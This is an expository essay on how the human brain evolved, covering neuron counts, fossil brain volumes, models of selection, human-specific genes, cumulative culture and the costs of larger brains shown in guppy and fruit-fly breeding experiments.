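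Later work shows that development doesn't force the parts to grow together. In *Genetic architecture supports mosaic brain evolution and independent brain–body size regulation*, Hager and colleagues (2012) studied more than 10,000 mice and found separate genetic variants affecting the sizes of seven brain parts. These sizes were weakly correlated or uncorrelated, so selection could change one part of a mouse brain without changing the others much. But these are small differences within one species, and mutations that enlarge the whole brain may still have caused much of the growth over millions of years.

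Simulations in *An agent-based model clarifies the importance of functional and developmental integration* suggest that linked growth does better when conditions vary and a fast, roughly correct change is enough, while separate growth does better when conditions are stable and the parts face different demands. The linkage between parts may therefore itself evolve. *Exploring Larval Axolotl Brain Development* found signs of both patterns in the growing brain of a salamander. The most likely history for human ancestors combines general brain enlargement with smaller adjustments to particular systems.

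### A primate brain with more neurons

Neuron counts can help test whether human intelligence required a new kind of brain, because such a brain might break the rules that relate neuron numbers to brain size in other primates. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues dissolve brain tissue into a uniform liquid, count the cell nuclei in small samples, and use a stain to tell which came from neurons. Four men's brains contained an average of about 86 billion neurons, 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex. *The uniqueness of the human brain* describes the cortex's share, about 19 per cent, as ordinary for a mammal.

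Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The human brain in numbers*, compared this figure with rules derived from other species. Rodent species with larger brains have larger and more widely spaced neurons. Their brain mass increases with the number of neurons raised to the power of about 1.55, so ten times as many neurons require a brain about 35 times as heavy. In primates, brain mass increases almost in proportion to the number of neurons. A 1.5-kilogram brain should have about 12 billion neurons under the rodent rule and 93 billion under the primate rule, which is close to the human figure.

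The prediction relies on a large extrapolation. The original primate rule came from six species, and the largest brain among them, a macaque's, weighed less than 90 grams. The human neuron count is also uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the data can't justify 86 billion and gives a range of 61 to 99 billion. Even the lower end is about five times what the rodent rule predicts, so the conclusion that humans have a primate type of brain is better supported than the exact number.

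*Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the ratio of neurons in the human cortex to neurons in the rest of the brain is as expected for a primate, and is not the highest among primates. Humans are exceptional in their total number of neurons, which is about three times that of gorillas or orangutans according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*.

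The total number of neurons in a brain can't explain intelligence on its own. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that an African elephant's brain had 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human brain, but 97.5 per cent of them were in the cerebellum. The rest of the elephant's brain had only about 6 billion, far fewer than the human cortex alone.

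These counts are good evidence against the idea that human intelligence needed a new way of building a brain. However, they don't measure how the neurons connect. Two brains with the same number of neurons in each part could work very differently, and a small change in wiring could have a large effect without changing any of these rules.

### New skills in old circuits

Reading is too recent for a brain region to have evolved for it. Yet Dehaene and Cohen (2007) report in *Cultural Recycling of Cortical Maps* that reading activates nearly the same place on the underside of the left hemisphere in people who use very different scripts. This area belongs to the system that recognises objects and faces. They propose that cultural skills take over circuits whose older function is similar enough, and that these circuits limit how people learn the skill. For example, the visual system tends to treat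 mirror images as the same object, which helps people recognise an animal from either side but makes it harder for children to learn to tell "b" from "d".

Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010), in *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, later scanned 10 adults who could not read, 22 who had learned to read as adults and 31 who had learned as children. In those who read better, the area responded more strongly to writing and slightly less to faces. This supports the idea that reading competes for space with an older use of the same tissue.

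The philosopher and cognitive scientist Michael Anderson generalized the idea in *Neural reuse* (2010). He reviewed 1,469 brain-imaging experiments covering eleven kinds of task, including vision, movement, language and reasoning. A typical region of the cortex was active in nine of the eleven kinds. Anderson argues that new abilities mostly combine existing circuits in new ways, and that these circuits keep their earlier uses. He also predicts that more recent abilities should use more widely scattered regions, because evolution had more existing circuits to draw on.

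Some circuits for physical space may also help people think about abstract ideas. Grid cells near the rat's hippocampus become active at regularly spaced points as the animal moves. These points form a triangular grid, which has six main directions. In human brain scans, the combined signal is stronger when a person moves along one of these directions in a virtual landscape.

In *Organizing conceptual knowledge in humans with a gridlike code*, Constantinescu, O'Reilly and Behrens (2016) looked for the same signal in a task that involved no movement through space. Volunteers watched pictures of birds whose necks and legs changed in length. Each bird corresponds to a point on an imaginary map, with neck length on one axis and leg length on the other, so each change of shape corresponds to a direction of travel. The brain signal varied with that direction in the sixfold pattern, in some regions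 that are also active during navigation, and was still present more than a week later.

A brain scan can show where activity changes, whether two tasks activate the same area and how learning alters that activity. But the usual method measures blood flow in small blocks of tissue, each with hundreds of thousands of neurons, so two tasks can activate the same block while using different neurons. Anderson's regions are larger and even more likely to contain separate circuits, so his figure of nine kinds of task per region is weak evidence that the same neurons are involved in all nine.

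A scan also can't show which use came first. We know the order for reading from history, but it is less clear for the bird shapes. Rats have grid cells too, so the circuit is probably old, but it may always have mapped anything that varies smoothly, with physical space as only one example. To find out, researchers would have to test in a wide range of mammals whether the same cells map things other than space.

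## What changed in the human line after it split from the chimpanzees?

Brain scans can't show the order in which abilities evolved, but fossil skulls can at least show when brains became larger. The space inside a skull has nearly the same volume as the brain that filled it. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) lists this volume for hominins, the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees.

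| Species | Lived (years ago) | Average volume (ml) | Range (ml) | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | 7 million | 360–370 | – | 1 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 million | 446 | 387–550 | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | about 2.0–1.5 million | 609 | 509–687 | 6 |
| *Homo ergaster* (Kenya) | about 1.6–1.5 million | 825 | 750–900 | 4 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 1.3–0.1 million | 959 | 780–1,225 | 15 |
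| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000–200,000 | 1,227 | 1,165–1,325 | 6 |
| Neanderthals | about 175,000–40,000 | 1,415 | 1,172–1,740 | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, late Ice Age | about 45,000–12,000 | 1,499 | 1,285–1,775 | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, living | today | 1,330 | – | over 500 |

For more than half the time since the split, hominins had ape-sized brains. A chimpanzee's brain averages about 405 ml. The oldest skull in the table, which some researchers don't accept as a hominin, held slightly less, and *Australopithecus afarensis* had only about 10 per cent more. Brain size also varies widely among living apes, and *The Taung child and the biogeographic and palaeoclimatic drivers* gives ranges of 307 to 461 ml for chimpanzees and 372 to 623 ml for gorillas.

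Many of the skulls are broken, so researchers have to reconstruct them before measuring them. They measured one skull from Java at 870 ml from the water a cast displaced, and at 959 ml from a digital reconstruction. Many dates are also uncertain by tens of thousands of years. A threefold increase is far larger than these errors, but a difference of 10 per cent between two species with a handful of skulls each may not be real.

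### When brains grew

In *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, Gingerich (2022) combined fourteen earlier studies into one series of 233 fossils from the last 3.2 million years. Average brain volume hardly changed until about 2 million years ago, rose until 1.5 million years ago, stayed roughly level until 700,000 years ago, then rose again until the end of the Ice Age. Statistical tests support all four phases, but the dates dividing them could be off by several hundred thousand years. *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins* cites a separate estimate of 2.1 million years ago for the start of the first rise.

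Hominins were making stone tools before that, at least 2.6 million years ago, and Tattersall and colleagues point out that the brains of *Australopithecus* and its close relatives did not grow afterwards. Two small-brained species also survived until recently. *Homo naledi* lived in southern Africa about 300,000 years ago with a brain of around 500 ml, and *Homo floresiensis* lived on the Indonesian island of Flores less than 100,000 years ago with a brain of about 430 ml. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, *Homo floresiensis* could nevertheless make sophisticated tools.

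Averaged over the whole series, brain volume grew by about 52 per cent per million years. At 25 years per generation, an average brain volume of one litre would increase by a hundredth of a millilitre per generation. *Evolving a Field* estimates that this growth required individuals with brains 10 per cent larger than average to have only about 0.1 per cent more offspring. That is very weak selection compared with what biologists measure in wild animals, and the true figure is probably even lower.

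With selection this weak, we should check whether genetic drift could have done the work alone. Measure brain size in standard deviations, the typical difference between an individual and the average. Under drift alone, the variance of the population's average grows by h²/N per generation, where h² is the share of the variation that is heritable and N is the effective population size. If h² is 0.5 and N is 10,000, the 127,600 generations in Gingerich's series give a variance of

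0.5 × 127,600 / 10,000 = 6.4,

so drift would typically move the average by √6.4, or about 2.5 standard deviations. It actually moved by 13.3. Drift becomes a plausible explanation only if the effective population size was a few hundred for three million years. Selection almost certainly favoured larger brains, or something that came with them.

### Growth within species or replacement of species

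Average brain size could have risen in two ways. Brains could have grown within each species because individuals with larger brains had more offspring. Or each species could have stayed much the same while the larger-brained species outlasted the others. Stephen Jay Gould and Niles Eldredge interpreted the hominin record in this second way, according to *Through Time and Across Traits*.

Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, tried to separate brain growth within species from growth through the arrival of new species. They collected 285 brain volumes and split the age of each fossil into the average age of its species and the fossil's distance from that average. The species average should predict brain size if brains grew only through the arrival of new species, while the distance from it should predict brain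 size if brains grew within species. To allow for uncertain dates, species names and family trees, they repeated the analysis on 1,000 versions of the data and 1,000 possible trees.

Later members of a species had larger brains than earlier ones, after accounting for body size. The average age of a species had no significant separate effect. Brain size also grew faster in more recent species, and fastest in Neanderthals. An earlier analysis, *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, likewise found that hominin brain size relative to body size grew at an accelerating rate.

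The analysis is weakest on body size. No individual weight estimate exists for 184 of the 285 skulls, so Püschel and colleagues drew a weight at random from the range for each skull's species. For better-known species, they also took period and region into account. They found no link between brain and body size within species, but random weights would tend to hide such a link. The link is also weak within living primate species, and another way of filling in the missing weights gave the same overall result. Still, the analysis can't rule out that brains and bodies grew together in some species.

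Tattersall and colleagues argue the opposite, that most increases in brain size came with new species. They find no increase among the East African fossils between about 2 million and 900,000 years ago. Skulls from Java do get larger, averaging 917 ml at the oldest site, 986 ml at a later one and 1,148 ml at the youngest. But they note that the youngest skulls may belong to a different species, in which case the trend within *Homo erectus* would be weaker.

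Much of the disagreement therefore depends on where one species ends and the next begins. *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent* found that 88 per cent of the increase in brain size happened within lineages when the fossils were divided into fewer species, and 64 per cent when they were divided into more. Either way, the loss of small-brained species also contributed to the increase.

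Tattersall and colleagues tentatively placed a large skull from Harbin, China (brain volume 1,420 ml) in *Homo heidelbergensis*, which strengthened the impression that later members of that species had larger brains. In 2025 Qiaomei Fu and colleagues reported ancient DNA evidence, in *Denisovan mitochondrial DNA from dental calculus of the >146,000-year-old Harbin cranium*, that the skull belonged to a Denisovan, from a group related to Neanderthals. Püschel and colleagues had left Denisovans out because no brain volume was available for them. The skull shows that a third group, besides Neanderthals and our own species, had brains of modern size.

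### A brain that grows as a by-product

The fossils show that something favoured larger brains, but selection may not have acted on brain size itself. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which human-sized brains evolve even though brain size has no direct effect on survival or fertility.

The model covers females from birth to age 47. It divides each female's body into the brain, the mature ovarian follicles (the structures that release eggs) and all other tissue. Her genes set what share of the energy available for growth each part receives at each age. Maintaining a kilogram of brain takes about ten times as much energy as maintaining a kilogram of ordinary tissue.

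Part of the brain's energy goes into learning and remembering skills, which bring in food. A more skilled female therefore has more energy to spend on all three tissues later. Her fertility is proportional to her follicles, and her chance of surviving from one age to the next is fixed, so selection acts directly only on follicles.

Now suppose a mutation diverts energy to the growing brain. The female has fewer follicles while she is young, but her skills later earn her enough food to grow more of them than she would otherwise have had. The mutation spreads because of the extra follicles, and the population ends up with larger brains. In simplified notation, the change in brain size per step of evolution is

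Δb = m × Σ L × S,

where the sum runs over all ages. S is the strength of selection for follicles at a given age, L measures how far mutations that enlarge the brain also add follicles at that age, and m is the supply of mutations.

An invented case with only two ages illustrates this. Selection is weaker late in life because fewer females live that long, so S is 1 for young females and 0.5 for old ones. If the mutations leave young females with fewer follicles (L = −1) and old ones with many more (L = 3), the sum of S × L is −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, and brains grow. If the later gain is only 1, the sum is −0.5, and brains shrink.

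Two conditions make the later gain large enough in the model. Females must get much of their food by solving problems alone, and those who already know a lot must keep benefiting from learning more. González-Forero started with a population with brains and bodies like those of *Australopithecus* and then switched to conditions of this kind. Brain size immediately jumped to about 0.6 kilograms, without any genetic change, and then evolved to 1.3 kilograms, the average for women today. But when the starting population had small bodies, the same conditions caused it to lose the brain entirely.

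### How much the model explains

The model's match to the modern human brain is less impressive than it sounds. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025), by the model's creator and a palaeoanthropologist, explains where the model's numbers come from. Twelve are measurements, such as the energy that brain tissue requires. Five were tuned by hand until growth during childhood looked roughly right, and three were chosen because they best fit adult brain and body sizes.

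The model's path to those sizes is a better test, and the results are mixed. For *Homo sapiens*, the growth takes about as long in the model as it did in the fossil record. But the model's Neanderthal brains reach full size far too early, and its *Homo habilis* brains swing between 400 and nearly 1,000 grams before settling. The model also leaves out sex and assumes that brains make no difference to survival. The last assumption is doubtful because *Slowly but Surely* reports that larger brains improve the survival of young primates. If they did so in hominins, selection acted directly on brain size after all.

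González-Forero and Gómez-Robles call the human brain in the model a by-product of selection for fertility, using "selection" in a narrow sense. The larger brain spreads because it leads to more skill, more food and eventually more offspring, which many biologists would call selection for a larger brain. The unfused skull bones of newborn mammals are a by-product in a stronger sense, because they did not spread by making birth easier. González-Forero separates direct selection from total selection, which includes indirect effects such as those of brain size on fertility. Total selection favours larger brains early in the simulation and turns slightly against them near the end. By then, somewhat smaller brains would be better, but the available genes can't produce them without other losses.

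To support the model, González-Forero and Gómez-Robles cite studies in which many of the same genes are active in the brain and the testes, and in which genes linked to skull shape are active in female reproductive organs. This makes a genetic link between brains and fertility plausible, but doesn't show that the link had the right direction and strength in human ancestors. An earlier study had concluded that direct selection on brain size must have driven the increase, but it assumed that selection on other traits didn't matter. González-Forero's model shows that this assumption is unsafe, though he says he has shown why large brains could have evolved, not why they did.

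### Food or company

The model also bears on an older argument about whether large brains evolved for finding and processing food (the ecological explanation) or for living with clever companions (the social one). *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) used an earlier version of the model to compare the two. In the best match for *Homo sapiens*, individuals solved 60 per cent of problems alone against nature, 30 per cent with a partner and 10 per cent in competition between groups.

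Cooperation made brains smaller in the model because a female could rely on her partner's skills and spend less energy on her own. Competition between individuals set off an arms race, but the resulting brains needed too much energy to last at human size. These results depend on how the model defines social interaction, with partners who are the same age and share the work but don't teach each other. The finding that learning must keep bringing benefits could easily reflect social life, since other people are the most likely source of more to learn.

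Comparisons between living species have not settled whether diet, social life or both drove the evolution of larger brains. DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017) concluded that diet predicts primate brain size but sociality does not, while Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2023) concluded that both affect its evolution. Even a strong correlation between group size and brain size would not show which caused the other. Large groups may have favoured large brains, or brains that had grown for another reason may have allowed animals to live in large groups.

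Climate records have the same problem. With so few jumps in brain size to explain and several climate records to choose from, some match is likely to turn up by chance. *Early Human Speciation, Brain Expansion and Dispersal Influenced by African Climate Pulses* links the largest jump, at about 1.9 million years ago, to a time when many lakes filled and dried up in East Africa, and the later growth to drier conditions with fewer lakes. Tattersall and colleagues note that brains grew separately in Africa, Europe and Asia, which suggests a cause that *Homo* carried with it or met everywhere, rather than one tied to a single region.

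### Genes that only humans carry

Whatever favoured larger brains had to work through mutations, and researchers can test some of these in the laboratory. *ARHGAP11B*, the gene that gave ferret embryos more progenitor cells, is a partial copy of an older gene. The copying error happened after the split from chimpanzees, and a later change of one DNA letter gave the protein a new ending. Heide, Haffner and colleagues (2020), in *Human-specific ARHGAP11B increases size and folding of primate neocortex in the fetal marmoset*, put the gene into marmosets, small monkeys whose cortex is normally almost smooth. The fetuses had a larger, folded neocortex with more neurons in the upper layers. The researchers ended the pregnancies before birth for ethical reasons, so nobody knows how the monkeys would have behaved.

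The *NOTCH2NL* genes are also human copies of an older gene. They strengthen a signal that keeps progenitors dividing, so the progenitors turn into neurons later. In *Human-Specific NOTCH2NL Genes Affect Notch Signaling and Cortical Neurogenesis*, Fiddes, Lodewijk and colleagues (2018) removed the genes from human organoids, which are small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. The progenitors turned into neurons sooner, and the organoids stayed smaller. The genes therefore have much the same effect as the sixth doubling in the earlier example.

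The human gene *SRGAP2C* changes how neurons connect. In *A human-specific modifier of cortical connectivity and circuit function*, Schmidt, Zhao and colleagues (2021) gave mice this gene. Neurons in the upper layers of their cortex received more connections from other parts of the cortex and responded more reliably when something touched the whiskers. The mice were also better at learning to tell textures apart. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a gain in ability, though only in one task and in an animal whose brain is very different from ours.

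A change can alter how an existing gene is controlled, without adding a new gene. Liu, Mosti and colleagues (2025), in *A human-specific enhancer fine-tunes radial glia potency and corticogenesis*, replaced a stretch of mouse DNA that controls a nearby gene with the human version. The mice grew a neocortex about 6.5 per cent larger. The human version differs from the chimpanzee's by only a few letters, which is the kind of regulatory change that François Jacob expected to matter most.

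The claim for *TKTL1* is more controversial. Nearly all living people have a version of this gene that encodes a protein differing from the Neanderthal one by a single amino acid. *Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex of modern humans than Neanderthals* (Pinson, Xing and colleagues, 2022) found that the modern version produced more progenitors and neurons in mouse and ferret embryos, and that human organoids with the older version made fewer. Herai, Szeto and colleagues (2023) objected that some people living today carry the older version. Pinson and colleagues replied that they had known of these rare carriers, who have no obvious abnormality, and that whether the effect in the embryo changes the adult brain is a separate question. Neanderthal skulls show no sign of a shortage of brain tissue, although volume alone can't show how many neurons were in the frontal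 lobes.

Extra neurons in an embryo don't by themselves make an animal more intelligent. Some die before birth, and the rest have to form useful connections and get enough energy throughout life. People with an extra copy of the chromosome region that contains the *NOTCH2NL* genes tend to have larger heads, but they also have higher rates of autism and developmental delay. The region contains other genes, so *NOTCH2NL* may not be responsible for these problems. No one has found that the extra copy makes people more intelligent. Each experiment also adds one human gene to an animal that lacks all the others, whereas each mutation in the human line spread among ancestors whose brains earlier mutations had already altered.

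### More capacity or a new kind of mind

Humans have much more cortex than chimpanzees, and this greater capacity alone might explain the difference in intelligence. In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) argue that human memory, language, mathematics and reasoning all improved because the brain could hold and process more information, with no need for a separate new mechanism for each.

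To produce a nested sequence such as ( [ ] ), one has to remember which bracket opened first while dealing with the second. Each further level adds one more item to remember. An animal that can hold two items in memory could therefore use the same method as a person who can hold five, yet fail completely on sequences the person finds easy. In *Recursive sequence generation in monkeys, children, U.S. adults, and native Amazonians*, Ferrigno, Cheyette and colleagues (2020) found that macaques could learn to produce short nested sequences, although they needed more training than the children did.

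Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, argue that human and animal minds differ in kind. In their view, many animals notice relations they can perceive, but only humans understand relations between relations. When an animal learns to match one pair of identical shapes with another, they say, it could be responding to how varied each picture looks rather than grasping sameness. A person can see that a king is to his country as a captain is to his ship, even though the two pairs look nothing alike. Penn and colleagues argue that other apparent successes in animals, including using tools and understanding other animals' intentions, have similarly simple explanations.

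To decide between the two views, we would need tasks that depend on abstract relations but put almost no load on memory. If apes still failed these after long training, capacity would be a poor explanation. Such tests are hard to design, because an ape may fail for lack of interest or because it doesn't understand what the experimenter wants. The genetic evidence doesn't settle the question either, because it includes both genes that add neurons and one that changes how neurons connect. The limited time since the split makes many small adjustments more likely than a large new mechanism, but a small change in wiring might be enough to produce the difference Penn and colleagues propose.

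An experiment with young children and apes complicates both positions. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans have evolved specialized skills of social cognition*, gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. In the physical tasks, such as tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities or choosing a tool, the children and chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent right, and the orangutans 59 per cent. In the social tasks, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze, the children scored about 74 per cent, the chimpanzees 36 and the orangutans 33.

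A child of that age already has a brain more than twice the size of a chimpanzee's. If extra capacity improved everything directly, the children should have done better on the physical tasks too. Cantlon and Piantadosi could still be right if extra capacity helps only after years of learning. But the social tests were not quite even, because the apes had to read signals from human experimenters, while the children had spent two years among people who teach and point. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for learning from others, which give them access to everything their group knows.

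### Knowledge that builds up

Chimpanzees learn from each other, and neighbouring groups use different tools. Humans also have cumulative culture, in which people keep what earlier generations worked out and add to it, until they have techniques that no one could invent alone in a lifetime. Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, tested for this ability with a puzzle box that had three stages, each building on the last and giving a better reward. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage. In five of eight groups of nursery-school children, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. The successful children taught and imitated each other and shared rewards, which the chimpanzees hardly did.

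A simple calculation shows why accurate copying matters so much. Suppose each generation loses a share f of what the previous one knew and adds an amount i of its own. Knowledge stops growing when losses equal gains, which happens at

K = i/f.

A group that loses half its knowledge in passing it to each new generation never has more than two generations' worth of inventions, while a group that loses 1 per cent can build up a hundred generations' worth, even if its people are no more inventive. A modest genetic improvement in attention to teachers, or in memory for long procedures, could therefore greatly increase what people can do.

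Knowledge also spreads faster than genes, because people can pass it to anyone, not only their children. If everyone who knows a technique teaches it to one other person per generation, the number of users doubles each time and reaches 10,000 in about 13 generations, or 330 years. A mutation with a 1 per cent advantage takes about 46,000 years to spread through a population of that size. People can also improve a technique on purpose and combine it with others straight away.

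Culture can in turn change which genes are useful, as when keeping dairy animals made it an advantage to digest milk in adulthood. Brains and culture may have driven each other in the same way. As culture gave people more to learn, selection would have favoured better learners, who then added to the culture. Püschel and colleagues note that accelerating brain growth fits such a feedback. The dates roughly fit too. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles cite evidence from the complexity of stone tools that cumulative culture arose in the Middle Pleistocene, between about 770,000 and 130,000 years ago, when brains were in their second phase of growth. Woodworking and the control of fire also became established then. But this feedback is hard to distinguish from a third cause that drove both brain growth and culture, and tools of wood or hide, which rarely survive, could have become complex much earlier.

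Tattersall and colleagues estimate that the average human brain has shrunk by about 11 per cent since the late Ice Age, while people developed farming, writing and mathematics. They suggest that thinking in symbols, which they link to the invention of language, needs less brain tissue than the older way of thinking did. They have no direct evidence for this, and smaller bodies or differences between the samples may account for part of the decline. Even if brain size had stayed constant, further brain growth could not explain what people have learned to do in the last 10,000 years.

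## Why did evolution not make humans more intelligent?

Hominin brains tripled in size and then stopped growing by the end of the last Ice Age. If a more capable brain would have been an improvement, why has it not already evolved? Bostrom and Sandberg call this question the evolutionary optimality challenge, and devised it to judge drugs and genetic changes meant to improve healthy people. Anyone who proposes a drug for better memory should be able to explain why human bodies don't already make something similar. If there is no good explanation, the drug probably has a drawback that nobody has noticed.

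Bostrom and Sandberg accept three kinds of explanation for why evolution has not already made a beneficial change. The change's drawbacks may have outweighed its benefits in the conditions in which humans evolved, but not now, because the trade-offs have changed. The change may be good by our own values without increasing the number of offspring. Or it may always have been an advantage, but evolution was unable to produce it, was stuck at a local optimum, or has not had enough time. All three apply to intelligence to some degree, though the experimental evidence is mostly about drawbacks.

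### The energy a brain uses

The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about a fifth of its resting energy. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* puts the share at 20 to 25 per cent, compared with about 8 per cent in monkeys and apes generally and 3 to 4 per cent in most mammals. Yet humans don't seem to use more energy at rest than other mammals of their size, so some other part of the body apparently had to use less.

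Aiello and Wheeler (1995), in *The expensive-tissue hypothesis*, proposed that a smaller gut freed energy for the human brain. Gram for gram, the gut and liver use about as much energy as the brain, and humans have a small gut for their size. On this account, the gut shrank because our ancestors switched to food that was easier to digest.

If this trade-off is general, mammals with larger brains should have smaller guts. Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler tested this prediction in 2011 on 100 mammal species, 23 of them primates. *Physical Activity Protects the Human Brain against Metabolic Stress* reports that they found no such link for the gut or any other organ that uses a lot of energy, once they controlled for fat-free body mass, but that mammals with larger brains tend to carry less fat. In *Big brains explained*, Potts (2011) took these results as evidence against a trade-off with the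 gut in human evolution. Fat and intelligence may be alternative ways to survive a food shortage, since an animal can either live off its reserves or find food that others miss.

The gut may still matter in some animals. Tsuboi, Husby and colleagues (2014) found in *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis* that cichlid fish with larger brains have smaller guts. *Testing the expensive-tissue hypothesis' prediction of inter-tissue competition* reports that, since 1995, researchers have also compared brains with livers, muscles and testes. With so many comparisons, a few will show trade-offs by chance.

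Humans may have found the energy for a larger brain in several ways at once. National Geographic's *Did humans trade guts for brains* mentions slower growth and walking on two legs, which takes less energy than climbing or knuckle-walking. Pontzer and colleagues (2016) measured daily energy use and found that humans use more than other apes, after allowing for body size. In that case, the brain did not have to take all its energy from other organs.

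Whatever the source, the brain's extra energy use matters much less today. An adult who uses 1,500 kilocalories a day at rest spends about 300 of them on the brain. A brain that used 10 per cent more would need another 30 kilocalories a day, roughly the energy in half a slice of bread. A forager in a bad season might not find that much extra food every day, but most people in rich countries would not notice the difference. Bostrom and Sandberg call this kind of change a changed trade-off.

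### Growing a brain and giving birth to it

A child's brain uses a far larger share of the body's energy. Estimates for newborns range from 60 to 87 per cent of resting use. Kuzawa and colleagues (2014) combined brain scans with growth records and found that the share peaks at about two-thirds around age five, when the body is growing most slowly. *The significance of the subplate* gives only 44 per cent at that age, so the numbers are uncertain. But the timing supports the view that children's bodies grow slowly because their brains use so much energy.

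Slow growth delays reproduction, and some children die during the delay. Suppose 2 per cent of children die each year and a mutation improves the brain but postpones adulthood by one year. Its carriers would have 2 per cent fewer offspring on average, because more of them would die before adulthood. If the mutation's other effects raised fitness by only 1 per cent, it would disappear.

Mothers also have to feed these children. Isler and van Schaik calculated that an ape with a brain of more than about 700 ml could not maintain its numbers if mothers raised their young alone. *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi* describes this limit as a "gray ceiling" and notes that every known *Homo naledi* brain was below it. Species with larger brains, such as *Homo erectus*, would have needed fathers, grandmothers or others to help provide food. Although the calculation was about apes, it shows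 how a change in social life could allow a larger brain without any change to the brain's own energy use.

The best-known explanation for the limit on brain size is birth. Walking upright favours a narrow pelvis, and a baby's head has to pass through it, so babies must be born before their brains grow too large. Dunsworth and colleagues (2012) proposed instead that the mother's energy supply determines when babies are born. Human pregnancies are not short for an ape of our size. By the ninth month, a mother's energy use is approaching twice her normal resting rate, which is close to the most that people can sustain for long. A few more weeks of growth would require more energy than she could supply, however wide her pelvis.

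Both explanations limit the brain at birth much more than in adulthood. A newborn's brain is less than a third of its adult size, so most of the growth comes later and doesn't depend on the pelvis. A species could evolve a larger adult brain by growing it for longer after birth, but its young would be helpless for longer. Caesarean sections, plentiful food and safe homes have now reduced all these problems, but too recently for human brains to have evolved in response.

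### Guppies bred for larger brains

Comparisons between species can't show whether a larger brain causes the disadvantages that go with it. In *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) addressed this by breeding small freshwater fish for brain size. They began with three separate stocks of 75 breeding pairs each. Weighing a brain means killing the fish, so they let each pair produce young first. They then bred one line from the young of the parents with the largest brains for their body length, and another from the young of the parents with the smallest.

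*Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* reports that after only two generations, relative brain size differed by 9 per cent between the large-brained and small-brained lines. Large-brained females did better on a test of learning which number of symbols marked the food. But the large-brained lines had smaller guts, especially in males, and produced fewer young. The fish showed the trade-off between brain and gut size that Navarrete and colleagues did not find in mammals.

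The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe questioned whether the test showed that larger brains improve learning. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues defended their interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013). *A larger brain confers a benefit* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014) supported it with a second kind of test, in which large-brained males learned the way through a maze to a female faster.

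By the fifth generation the lines differed by 15.4 per cent in relative brain size and 11.9 per cent in number of neurons, but the advantage didn't extend to everything. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* tested 96 females from the seventh generation on a task where the correct choice kept switching, and found no effect of brain size on how they learned. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* found that large-brained females survived better than small-brained ones when predators were present, but that brain size made no difference for males. So whether a larger brain raises a guppy's fitness depends on its sex and on how dangerous its surroundings are.

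All these comparisons are between fish bred for large brains and fish bred for small ones, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from improvement in one line and how much from decline in the other. Guppies are also very unlike mammals. Leslie Aiello, who proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis with Peter Wheeler, told National Geographic that she was wary of extending the result and would like to see similar work in mice (*Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*).

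*Brain size, gut size and cognitive abilities* (Goncerzewicz, Górkiewicz and colleagues, 2022) reports a different result in mice bred for high or low resting energy use. The high-energy mice had larger guts, hearts and livers, but their brains were no larger. They still learned faster which bottle held sugar water and which to avoid because it was bitter. In slices of their hippocampus, connections between neurons also strengthened more after stimulation. The study had only one high line and one low line, so chance may have contributed to these differences, although the researchers calculated that the difference in strengthening was too large for genetic drift to explain. Learning can apparently improve without a larger brain or a smaller gut, at least in animals that can eat as much as they like.

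### Flies bred for learning

Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, selected for learning itself over 51 generations. They offered fruit flies two fruit-flavoured jellies to lay eggs on, one spiked with bitter quinine. A few hours later they offered both flavours again without the quinine, and raised the next generation from the eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter, so flies that remembered which flavour to avoid left more young. After about 15 generations, the selected flies were markedly better at this than before, and they also did better with flavours that were new to them.

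The improvement in learning came with disadvantages. *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery and Kawecki, 2003) reports that larvae from the selected populations did worse than larvae from unselected ones when they had to compete for food, even though the learning task was for adult flies. This happened in all the replicate populations, and crossing the replicates with each other didn't remove the difference, so inbreeding was not the cause. *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery and Kawecki, 2004) reports that using the ability also had a disadvantage, since flies from the high-learning lines laid eggs more slowly when they repeatedly had to learn.

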